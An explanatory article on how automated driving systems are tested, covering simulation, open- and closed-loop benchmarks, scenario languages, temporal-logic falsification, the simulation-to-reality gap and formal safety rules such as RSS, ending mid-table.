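# Testing automated vehicles in simulation: formal proof, scenario tests and interaction with human road users

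## Automated vehicles and the simulators that test them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving in a vehicle within stated conditions. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example. Before a company removes the human driver, it must show that its system is safe enough. It does most of the testing in simulation, where a computer program models the road, the weather and the other traffic. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for such systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

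### What an ADS does

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) splits driving into tactical and operational functions, and an automated driving system (ADS) has to perform both. Tactical functions include deciding whether to overtake and when to begin. Operational functions are the small, continuous corrections of steering, braking and acceleration that keep the vehicle in its lane or maintain a gap.

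Engineers have traditionally divided this work among four modules. Perception turns the data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the vehicle, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the connections between the modules are weak, because a perception module can do well on detection scores that have little to do with planning, and a prediction module can produce forecasts that the planner cannot use.

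Many developers therefore build end-to-end systems, which they train as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving plan. These systems often keep some internal structure, but developers train all of it to improve the final driving. They are harder to inspect. In a paper submitted to the UN working group in October 2026 and listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised the concern that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the root cause of a crash.

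Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer intends it to work. An ODD can be very small. For example, the Commission's regulation covers automated valet parking, where the vehicle drives itself around a parking area at no more than 30 km/h. The ODD also determines how to interpret a test result. A skid on ice counts against a system whose ODD includes ice, but for a system restricted to dry roads, the tester should instead check whether it detects the ice and stops.

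Driver assistance is distinct from automated driving, even where the hardware looks the same. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the engineering body SAE, defines levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and only Levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering or speed, but the human remains the driver, even after they stop watching the road. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale of driving automation because it steps in only for a moment. On a summary chart, SAE (2022) tells the occupant of an automated vehicle "You are not driving", even in the driver's seat. This distinction matters a lot for testing because the developer of an assistance system can count on a person to catch some of its mistakes, whereas the evidence for a driverless system must hold without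 human help.

### Where developers test

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compares three places for testing by how much the tester controls. On a public road, the tester chooses only the route, and the other road users are real people. On a closed track, the tester also decides how the surrounding vehicles and obstacles behave. Simulation adds control over the map and the weather, and it allows situations too dangerous to stage with real cars. The tester can also repeat a situation a thousand times, changing one speed slightly each time.

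Public roads are the most realistic place to test because the tyres, sensors and other road users are all real. Track tests use real tyres and sensors but replace the other road users with props or instructed drivers. Simulation is the least realistic because all of these are models, and an error in any model can make a vehicle pass a test it should fail.

### One cycle of a simulation

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) describes a test environment made of three programs: a test case generator, a simulator and an oracle.

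1. The generator fixes the starting state: the route, position and speed of every road user.
2. The simulator works out what the vehicle under test can perceive from where it is, and passes this to the driving software.
3. The driving software responds with its next movement.
4. The other road users make their own next movements.
5. The simulator updates the positions and speeds on its map, and the cycle returns to step 2.
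6. The oracle, a program that holds the pass criteria, checks the resulting sequence of states and issues a verdict.

If the software plans ten times a second, a twenty-second manoeuvre takes two hundred passes through this loop. The oracle's criteria matter as much as the physics. A vehicle that never moves satisfies a rule against collisions, so a good oracle also checks that the vehicle makes progress and obeys traffic law.

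Simulators differ most at step 2. Some give the planner a finished list of objects ("car, 70 m away, 50 km/h"). This needs little computing and isolates the quality of the decisions, but it can't show whether the software would overlook a dark car at dusk. Other simulators generate camera images and lidar returns, so they test perception too. An end-to-end system that works from camera images can only drive in a simulator of this kind. The newest of these use neural networks to reconstruct scenes from recorded drives.

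A simulator can look realistic even if its traffic does not behave realistically. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that existing tools concentrate on graphical realism, while popular platforms such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move the vehicles around the one being tested by simple rules or by replaying recordings.

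### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

The cycle above is a closed loop because what the vehicle under test does at one step changes what it meets at the next. Much published testing of driving software is open-loop. The tester shows the software a recorded moment, then collects and scores its plan for the next few seconds. The vehicle never carries out the plan, and the next moment again comes from the recording. These tests are fast and exactly repeatable.

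The plan can be scored by its average displacement error, which is the average distance between the planned position and the human driver's position at the same moment. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by KE:SAI, one of the groups behind a driving-software competition, gives an example in which this measure favours a dangerous plan over a safe one. The recorded human drives at 100 km/h. One plan stays in the lane at a safe 70 km/h. It falls 8.3 m further behind the recorded car every second, and its error over some four seconds averages 18.75 m. Another plan keeps up the speed but swerves 1.8 m to the right, off the road. Its error is 0.90 m, so it scores about twenty times better than the safe plan.

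NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, repairs the score. It moves a simulated vehicle along a four-second plan, without replanning, and computes

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC stands for causing no collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Violating either can reduce the whole score to zero. The other terms rate time-to-collision (the time until two road users would collide if both kept their speed and direction), comfort and progress. On a simplified version of this score, KE:SAI's slow plan gets 0.70 and the swerve gets 0.

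NAVSIM's score is a much better measure, but it still scores each plan separately, and the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores for methods that had been tested in both open and closed loop. Across seven methods, distance from the recorded path had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance, and the method with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM's score did far better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods, where 1 would mean the same order. Eight is a small sample, and some methods did change places. A planner named SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution, because SafeDrive had the best safety ratings of the eight but lost points for driving too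 slowly.

A correlation between rankings also doesn't show whether any of the ranked systems drives well. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a basic skill, turning at a junction. Four released models produced successful plans for 86–95% of the turns in NAVSIM. In three closed-loop simulators, the same models passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. The models most often failed because the car left the road or hit something beside it, and collisions with other vehicles accounted for a small share of failures.

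The usual explanation is that errors compound. A small error takes a model trained on human driving to a position that its training data doesn't cover, where it makes a larger error. Gao and colleagues measured part of this effect inside junctions. One model's plans strayed from a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames when each plan started from a recorded position, and in 12% when each started from where the model's own driving had taken the car. Turning the car by only 4° at the junction entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. An open-loop test cannot detect compounding errors because it puts the vehicle back on the human's path before every plan.

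Developers who rely on open-loop scores to decide on software updates risk accepting ones that make a planner worse. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tracked twelve runs in which a planner went through successive updates. The final version had lower open-loop error than the original in six runs, but it scored worse on all four closed-loop measures in all twelve. Many of the closed-loop differences were too small to separate from noise.

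Even when a simulation is closed-loop for the vehicle under test, the other traffic may not respond to it. In log replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the vehicle does, so a replayed car will drive straight into a vehicle that was not there in the recording. Whether this matters depends on the situation, but it often does at junctions.

### The yield sign

One such junction is the example from here on. The vehicle under test approaches a yield sign, where its road merges into a main road. Another car is coming along the main road and has priority. A third vehicle may be somewhere beyond the junction, limiting the space to merge into. Li and colleagues use this set-up in both of their papers, and five quantities describe it.

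| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_e | distance from the vehicle under test to the merge point |
| v_e | speed of the vehicle under test |
| x_a | distance from the approaching car to the merge point |
| v_a | speed of the approaching car |
| x_f | free space beyond the junction, up to the next vehicle ahead |

The *e* stands for "ego vehicle", the usual name in papers for the vehicle under test. The manoeuvre has two phases. In the caution phase, the vehicle approaches the sign at a speed from which it can still stop. In the progress phase, it commits to proceeding and has to keep clear of the approaching car behind it without hitting the vehicle ahead.

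An example with round numbers shows how much depends on details. Suppose the vehicle is stopped 10 m before the merge point, the road beyond is clear, and the approaching car is 70 m from the merge point at 50 km/h, about five seconds away. If the vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches the merge point after 3.2 seconds, travelling at 23 km/h, with the other car 26 m behind and closing. If the vehicle keeps accelerating and the other car does not brake, the distance between their front ends shrinks to about 12 m before their speeds match. Allowing for the vehicle's length, the gap is about 7 m, which the other car covers in half a second.

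No crash occurs in this run, so an oracle that checks only for contact passes it, but one that checks whether the vehicle yielded would probably fail it. A human driver on the main road would quite likely have braked, which a replayed car cannot do, so the simulated gap may differ from the gap on a real road.

Regulators use versions of the same situation. In one of the Commission's tests for valet parking, another vehicle reaches a junction or merging area at about the same time as the automated vehicle, which must respect the right of way.

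### What a test programme can claim

A developer who has worked through this junction might claim to have proved that no collision will happen under stated assumptions. For example, the proof might show that a vehicle following a given rule always merges safely if cars on the main road keep to the speed limit and the brakes deliver a certain deceleration. A proof requires a model of the system, and Li and colleagues (2024) consider it virtually impossible to model a complete ADS this way because it is complex and its AI components are black boxes. They therefore regard testing as the only way to validate the whole system.

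Testing alone supports only the weaker claim that no failure was found, and the strength of that evidence depends on the tests. Li and colleagues (2025) imagine a vehicle that drives through the merge at constant speed without looking. If a collision requires both cars to be within 5 m of the merge point at the same time, and both travel at the same speed, they can collide only when their starting distances, x_e and x_a, differ by 10 m or less. The vehicle passes every other test case, so a programme that drew starting distances at random from a long stretch of road would record many passes.

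Fleet operators and insurers tend to want a statistical limit, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles. Establishing one requires knowing how often each situation occurs in real driving, which a simulator cannot supply. Driving on real roads supplies this information, but it takes billions of miles.

The UN rules require automated vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Anyone claiming that a vehicle meets this standard has to specify whether the human driver is average or attentive, and which situations were tested. A vehicle can also meet the standard overall but fall short of it at a particular junction. Li and colleagues warned in 2024 that a comparison showing automated vehicles doing better than people may miss cases where the automated vehicle fails and a human would have coped.

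## Scenarios: how a traffic situation becomes a test

Engineers usually start from a phrase such as "merging at a yield sign", but a simulator needs exact positions and speeds. Scenario-based testing is a method for converting the phrase into these values and then finding the ones at which the vehicle fails.

### Scene, scenario and test case

A scene is a snapshot of the traffic. For example, the vehicle under test stands 10 m before the merge point, and the approaching car is 70 m away, travelling at 50 km/h. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, such as the ten seconds in which the vehicle pulls out and the other car closes up behind it. In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) trace both definitions to earlier research and note that the safety standard ISO 21448 has adopted them.

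The same standard defines a test case as a scenario with pass/fail criteria added, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). Li and colleagues instead keep the criteria in the oracle, so their test case is only the stimulus, with every starting position and speed fixed. This narrower definition is more convenient for automated search, which changes the stimulus thousands of times while the criteria stay the same.

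How a scenario unfolds from a given starting scene depends on the driving program, since one program may wait for the approaching car and another may pull out in front of it. Neurohr and colleagues therefore distinguish what an engineer specifies before a run from the full record of positions after it.

### Four levels of detail

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) proposed three levels of description: functional, logical and concrete. Abstract scenarios came later, with a first definition in 2021, when developers moved on to city traffic and needed a more formal way to describe complicated situations. The yield sign looks like this at each level, using the symbols introduced earlier:

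| Level | Content | The yield sign |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | A vehicle at a yield sign joins a main road while a car with priority approaches. |
| Abstract | Formal conditions that the events must meet | The approaching car stays on the main road. At some moment it is less than 8 s from the merge point while the vehicle under test is still on the side road. Later, the vehicle under test is on the main road. |
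| Logical | A range for each quantity | x_e = 10 m, v_e = 0, x_a from 30 to 150 m, v_a from 30 to 70 km/h, x_f from 20 to 200 m |
| Concrete | One value for each quantity | x_e = 10 m, v_e = 0, x_a = 70 m, v_a = 50 km/h, x_f = 200 m |

Functional scenarios are for people, for example in an early meeting about hazards. Only the concrete scenario is ready to run.

Even this small logical scenario contains 121 × 41 × 37 = 183,557 concrete ones if x_a varies in steps of 1 m, v_a in steps of 1 km/h and x_f in steps of 5 m. At twenty seconds each, one computer running in real time would need 42 days to simulate them all. Halving all three steps multiplies the number by about eight, and varying the vehicle's own starting position and speed would increase it further.

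Abstract and logical scenarios are easy to confuse because both stand for many concrete scenarios. A logical scenario lists its degrees of freedom as parameters, whereas an abstract scenario allows anything its conditions do not rule out. If the approaching car can either hold its speed or slow down in each of twenty seconds, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories. An abstract scenario can describe them all in one line of temporal logic, but a logical scenario needs twenty yes/no parameters. Neurohr and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

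Abstract scenarios are compact, but it is harder to generate test cases from them. A program can draw thousands of test cases from a logical scenario in seconds by picking a number from each range. To draw one from an abstract scenario, it has to solve a system of constraints, and for some logics no algorithm can always do this. Abstract scenarios are better for checking whether a recorded drive contains the situation they describe. Neurohr and colleagues expect the two to be equally expressive in practice, so the choice depends mainly on whether a team is generalising from data or writing down what experts know.

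### Where scenarios come from

Recorded traffic shows how people actually behave. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) consists of concrete scenarios from recordings of German motorways, selected to match the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how such recordings can be used to add to the higher levels. An analyst finds a concrete scenario in the data and checks whether its values fall within an existing logical scenario. If they don't, the analyst creates a new logical scenario. For example, a recorded merge in which the main-road car was 160 m away would fall outside the ranges in the table.

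The information missing from a traffic recording depends on the sensor. Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues (2024) compare several sensors in *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation*. A lidar on a pole can record a junction for weeks, but it does not capture vehicle lights. This matters at a yield sign, where a driver waiting to merge may rely on the other car's indicator to tell whether it is about to turn off. A camera in an aircraft covers a larger area for about two hours, but it also misses lights and small road users, and it cannot work at night or in fog. Crashes are so rare that any of these sensors is unlikely to record one. Eisemann and colleagues therefore used crash and police records to choose sites with many accidents of a relevant type, where they could expect to record near misses.

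Crash databases record rare events. The German GIDAS reconstructions cover up to 30 seconds before an accident, but they lack accurate trajectories and include only selected accidents. They also contain no successful merges, so they provide no data on how drivers usually avoid a crash. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to turn written crash reports into scenarios with adjustable values. One report yields many variants, but any values missing from the report must come from another source.

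Experts can describe dangers that nobody has recorded, including those specific to automated vehicles, but they can only list the ones they think of. Developers can also derive scenarios systematically from traffic rules, as one car manufacturer did when it derived a set of logical scenarios from the lane-keeping regulation. But rules describe how people should drive, and a vehicle at a yield sign also has to cope with a speeding driver on the main road.

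Generative models learn from recorded traffic and produce new trajectories. These can fill gaps in the data, but a trajectory that looks plausible may not resemble any real crash. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi (2025), in *Synthetic versus real*, note that the realism of synthetic critical scenarios is unknown. They test one public set by comparing its collisions with those that companies reported to the California authorities.

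### Scenario languages

The industry standard, OpenSCENARIO from the standards body ASAM, comes in two forms. The older form uses XML, a general file format, and lists what each road user does and when. It first described concrete scenarios, and version 1.1 added parameter ranges. In 2022 ASAM standardised a separate language, OpenSCENARIO DSL, for abstract scenarios. The standard does not specify how to generate runs from an abstract scenario, so toolmakers must work that out, and Neurohr and colleagues found in 2025 that implementations had yet to appear. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) presents an implementation that combines a constraint solver with motion planning and a monitor.

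Scenic, a research language, treats a scenario as a program with random values. *ScenicRules* (2026) uses it to build a driving benchmark because a single program can represent many situations of the same kind. *VAST* (2026) also prefers it to OpenSCENARIO, on the grounds that probability distributions and constraints are part of the core language. In plain pseudocode, the yield sign might look like this:

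```
vehicle_under_test: on side_road, 10 m before merge_point, stopped

approaching_car:    on main_road, uniform(30, 150) m before merge_point
                    speed = normal(mean 50, spread 8) km/h

next_vehicle:       on main_road, uniform(20, 200) m beyond merge_point
                    speed = 50 km/h

require approaching_car.speed between 30 and 70 km/h
require approaching_car reaches merge_point in less than 8 s

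approaching_car does:
    keep speed
    if vehicle_under_test enters main_road less than 40 m ahead:
        wait uniform(0.5, 2.0) s, then brake
```

The first three blocks define a logical scenario with probabilities attached. Scenic draws values at random and discards any combination that breaks a `require` line, such as a slow car that is still far away. If the requirements are very tight, it may never find a valid case. The last block makes the approaching car react. If the final two lines were removed, the car would drive on without reacting, as in log replay.

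Both languages require technical skill to use. Abouelazm, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Simulation and Usability*, describe OpenSCENARIO as verbose and object that Scenic users have to program. Their alternative is a graphical tool in which a traffic expert picks a junction on a map and places road users there.

### From requirement to formula

A scenario describes the situation, but the oracle also needs a criterion it can compute, and "leave enough room when merging" is too vague. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number. Its operators join these statements with "not", "and" and "or" and add time limits. For example, G[0,10] means "at every moment from 0 to 10 seconds", and F[0,10] means "at some moment from 0 to 10 seconds". The operator "until" requires one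 condition to hold until another becomes true.

For the merge, let p be the distance from the merge point to the front of the vehicle under test, counted as negative before the vehicle gets there. Let gap be the empty road between the two cars, measured through the merge point. One possible requirement is

G[0,10] ( p ≤ 0 or gap ≥ 5 )

In words, at every moment the vehicle either has not reached the main road or is at least 5 m from the other car.

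An ordinary oracle would return only "pass" or "fail". STL also allows a program to compute a robustness value, which is positive if the requirement holds and negative if the run violates it. Its size measures the margin. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules, which for this formula work as follows:

- The robustness of "gap ≥ 5" is gap − 5, and that of "p ≤ 0" is −p.
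- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- G takes the smallest value in its time interval, and F takes the largest.

The concrete scenario in the table is the merge worked through earlier, in which the vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² to 50 km/h and the approaching car does not brake. Both cars are 5 m long. All values except the time are in metres.

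| Time (s) | p | gap | −p | gap − 5 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 55.0 | 10 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | −6 | 31.2 | 6 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 15.4 | −6 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 15 | 10.6 | −15 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 26 | 7.7 | −26 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 39 | 6.8 | −39 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 53 | 6.8 | −53 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

From the seventh second on, the speeds match and the gap stays at 6.8 m. The smallest value in the last column is 1.8, so the run satisfies the requirement with a robustness of +1.8 m. The logic makes the criterion exact, but the engineer still has to choose the minimum gap. With a minimum of 10 m, the same run would have failed with a robustness of −3.2 m.

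To fail a vehicle that never leaves the sign, the engineer can add "and F[0,30] (p ≥ 5)", which requires the vehicle to be at least 5 m down the main road at some point in the first 30 seconds. If one requirement is measured in metres and another in km/h, however, the smaller number is not necessarily the more serious one. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide each quantity by a typical value. This doesn't change whether a margin is positive or negative, so the verdict stays the same, but the choice of typical values affects which margin looks smallest.

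### Searching for a failure

In falsification, the program runs a test case, computes its robustness, and chooses new starting values that might lower it. It repeats this until the robustness becomes negative, which means the test case violates the requirement.

Suppose the driving software follows this rule: pull out if the approaching car is at least five seconds away, otherwise wait. With the approaching car at 50 km/h, the search could try shorter distances. The robustness is +31.8 m when the car starts 100 m away, +11.8 m at 80 m and +1.8 m at 70 m. At 69 m the car is just under five seconds away, so the vehicle waits and the robustness jumps to +10 m. Changing the speed by 1 km/h at 70 m doesn't lower the robustness either, because the vehicle waits for a car at 51 km/h, and a car at 49 km/h leaves a larger gap.

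A search that changes one value at a time would stop here, at a local minimum, and miss a fault in the software. If the other car starts 77 m away at 55 km/h, it is again just over five seconds from the merge point, so the vehicle pulls out, but the robustness is now −1.4 m. If the other car starts 84 m away at 60 km/h, the cars touch. The five-second rule gives the vehicle the same amount of time whatever the other car's speed, but the vehicle needs longer to match a faster car.

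Practical tools use various methods to escape such traps. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse test case to explore elsewhere. Other methods build a faster approximation of the simulator and use it to decide which full simulation to run next. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model, which proposes the next input based on the names of the inputs and outputs, the results of earlier runs and the moment at which the margin was smallest.

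One example is a car model that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Full throttle for only part of the run produces a peak of 119.6 within that window and a robustness of about +0.4, while full throttle throughout reaches 120.2 and fails. The name "throttle" gives a language model a strong hint that a numerical optimiser can't use. On six of the 21 requirements in a standard competition set, the language model typically found a violation on its first attempt. On 14 of the 21, it needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools. These benchmarks cover engineered systems in general, and a complete ADS has a much larger search space.

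Adversarial search applies the method to behaviour as well as starting values. It may change when the approaching car accelerates, or move a parked van to hide a cyclist. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate a threat and write it as a Scenic program. An optimiser then adjusted nearby traffic to block escape routes and sightlines. Across eight types of situation and three driving programs, 82% of the resulting tests ended in a collision, compared with 75% for the best earlier method. Adjusting six background cars worked less well than adjusting four, possibly because the disorder made the vehicle under test drive more cautiously.

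### From the simulator to the track

A failure in simulation may come from a fault in the driving software or in the simulator. In 2020, developers of Scenic and their industry partners did an early check for this with a real automated car at a test facility. In their scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car and hesitates partway. The scenario set ranges for when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they paused. The developers and their partners calculated the robustness value from a formal safety requirement.

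The team ran more than a thousand variants in simulation. For the track, they selected some that were clearly safe, some near the limit and some that violated the requirement. Programmable equipment then moved a dummy pedestrian along the same path as in the simulation. On the track, 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

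These results support using simulation to decide what to try on a track, since track time is scarce and more than half of the predicted failures were real. They are weaker evidence about the simulator in general, because the experiment covered one car and one type of situation, with few track runs. The 93.3% figure also depends on which safe cases the team selected, and would probably have been higher if they had chosen only cases with a very large margin. The pedestrian followed a fixed path, so the experiment could not show whether simulated people respond realistically to a car.

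Liu and colleagues later recreated two of their generated scenarios on a closed road and ran each one fifteen times. In one, the car failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle in 73.3% of runs. In the other, it failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 60% of runs. The car failed this often even though the researchers had made the tests easier for safety, for example by limiting its speed. The failures were therefore not just artifacts of the simulator. But the team tested only dangerous scenarios on the road, so the results don't show how often the car would pass a scenario there after passing it in simulation.

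Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that their simulation missed some real failures and produced others that did not occur on the real track. They drove a small model car around an indoor track and compared it with a simulated copy. In the harder layout, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. Software with separate perception and planning modules failed in four of eight real runs but in none of eight simulated ones. An end-to-end system passed all five real runs and failed all five simulated ones.

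They then gave the modular software the true positions of the obstacles, bypassing its perception. It passed all eight runs in reality and in simulation, so the failures that simulation had missed came from perception. The best match came from a mixed method in which the real car drove on the real track and the computer inserted only the obstacles into its sensor data. This method exactly reproduced the results in the harder layout, with four failures in eight runs for the modular software and none in five for the end-to-end system. Tests of a toy-sized car in one laboratory cannot establish error rates for full-size vehicles, but they show that a single simulator can be too lenient for one system and too strict for another.

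Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call these errors false confidence and false alarms. They reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. Most of the studies try to reduce the difference, and only 61 measured it in more than one way, for example by comparing both the sensor data and the resulting driving. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, includes reports from engineers that simulation results do not always carry over to deployed vehicles.

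### Tests that no vehicle could pass

Critics of adversarial search object that it can produce failures that are not the vehicle's fault. If the search controls the approaching car's acceleration, it can make that car chase and ram the vehicle under test. It can also choose a starting state in which a collision is unavoidable. Suppose the vehicle starts 3 m before the merge point at 30 km/h, just as another car reaches that point. Even with hard braking at 8 m/s², the vehicle needs 4.3 m to stop. A collision in this case gives no information about the quality of the software, and a developer who tunes the software against many such cases may only make it overly cautious.

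One solution is to keep only tests that have a safe response. Zeng and colleagues describe earlier methods that do this with two searches. One of them, STRIVE, first searches for movements of other road users that cause a vehicle controlled by the planner to crash. It then searches for a path that would have avoided the crash, and accepts the scenario only if it finds one. Other researchers calculate which positions the vehicle could still have reached, or check whether a reference driver could have handled the situation.

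Generating the attack and the response together is harder, because each can interfere with the other. Zeng and colleagues show this for a car that cuts in sharply. If the program adjusts both cars to meet a single combined goal, the part that keeps the vehicle under test safe may push the attacking car away, which removes the danger. The attacking car may also keep adjusting to the vehicle's response until it brakes to a standstill in front of that vehicle.

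The method assigns each STL condition to one road user and solves the scenario in stages. The program first finds the attacker's movements while the vehicle under test continues without reacting. It then fixes those movements and searches for a safe response, which may begin only once the attack is observable. Finally, a monitor checks the complete scenario against the original formula. In the cut-in example, the vehicle avoids a crash by braking at 2.8 m/s², well within its braking limit.

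The method's share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than that of a combined goal the researchers had tuned separately for each scenario type. Starting from written descriptions, the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the available data could represent. Planners trained on driving data still failed more often on these scenarios than on the originals, so filtering for fairness still leaves difficult scenarios.

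The fault in the five-second rule passes such a filter easily, because the vehicle could have waited at the sign. Other cases depend on which responses the tester allows. A path that is safe in hindsight may require the vehicle to react before it could have known about the danger, so Zeng and colleagues restrict when the response may begin. The tester must also decide how hard the vehicle may brake.

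A test should also start early enough to include any mistake by the vehicle that led to the critical situation. The vehicle that is 3 m from the merge point at 30 km/h cannot avoid the crash, but it may have driven itself into that position through a mistake a second or two earlier. Some crashes are unavoidable however early the test begins. They still injure people, so a developer has to account for them elsewhere, for example in estimates of crash rates and severity.

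### What a search can show

A failure that survives these checks is strong evidence of a specific fault. It disproves any claim that the vehicle always meets the requirement, and engineers can replay it, find the cause and test the repair. It doesn't show how often the fault would matter on the road. Liu and colleagues' 82% collision rate, for example, comes from a search designed to cause collisions, so it can't be used to estimate a crash rate.

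A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because it may have missed a violation that exists. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) deliberately used requirements that simulated annealing could violate in 55% to 90% of attempts, so 10% to 45% of the searches failed even though a violation existed.

Repeating the search helps if the chance of missing a fault is known. If each search has a 45% chance of missing it, ten independent searches would all miss it only about three times in 10,000. For an unknown fault, nobody knows this chance, and it could be close to 100% if the fault occupies a tiny part of the search space. Repeated searches may also get stuck in the same place, as they could at 70 m and 50 km/h. No search can find a fault that depends on something the scenario leaves out, such as a cyclist beside the approaching car.

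In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that scenario-based testing still lacks a principled rule for when to stop and a way to estimate the remaining risk. They propose estimating a probability of failure per scenario, drawing on established work on software reliability.

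## What a formal proof of safe driving establishes

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. Formal verification replaces the search with a proof. Engineers describe the vehicle and its surroundings as a mathematical model, state a requirement such as "no collision", and prove that every possible behaviour of the model meets it.

A simple theorem shows how formal proof differs from testing. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b stops after v²/(2b) metres. This follows from the laws of motion for every speed and braking rate, whereas a tester who has measured the stopping distance at 50 and 70 km/h still has to estimate it at 60. But the theorem assumes that the car brakes at rate b, while the test includes the grip of real tyres. On ice the theorem remains true, but the car travels further than it predicts because the tyres can't grip well enough to brake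 at rate b.

A proof therefore covers every behaviour of the model, but nothing outside it. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) rates formal methods above simulation and road tests for coverage of possible scenarios, but below both for realism, because proofs become unmanageable as models gain detail. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) calls the difference between the model and the world the "reality gap" and describes the operating environment as arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems.

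### The premises

To get from a theorem about a model to the conclusion that a real vehicle will not cause a collision, a developer needs four premises:

1. The vehicle model is accurate. For example, the real brakes are at least as strong as the modelled ones.
2. Other road users stay within the assumed limits.
3. Perception reports the scene correctly.
4. The running software implements what the engineers verified.

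The theorem applies to the road if all four hold, but if any one fails, the proof no longer rules out a crash.

### A following distance with a proof

The best-known set of provable driving rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Each rule pairs a condition that the vehicle can check at any moment with a response that keeps the vehicle safe if the response starts while the condition holds.

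The simplest rule concerns one car following another. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond and happens to be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes, less sharply than the car ahead. The minimum safe distance between them is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and B is the hardest braking by the car ahead.

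Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

- During the response time, the rear car covers 7.5 + 0.4 = 7.9 m and reaches 16.5 m/s.
- It then needs 16.5²/8 = 34.0 m to stop, which makes 41.9 m in total.
- The front car stops after 15²/16 = 14.1 m.
- The rear car therefore has to start at least 41.9 − 14.1 = 27.8 m behind.

This calculation compares only the cars' stopping positions, but Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* why it also rules out a collision before they stop. Because b is smaller than B, the front car is slower than the rear car from the moment their speeds are equal, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula covers both.

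The result depends heavily on the assumed values.

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
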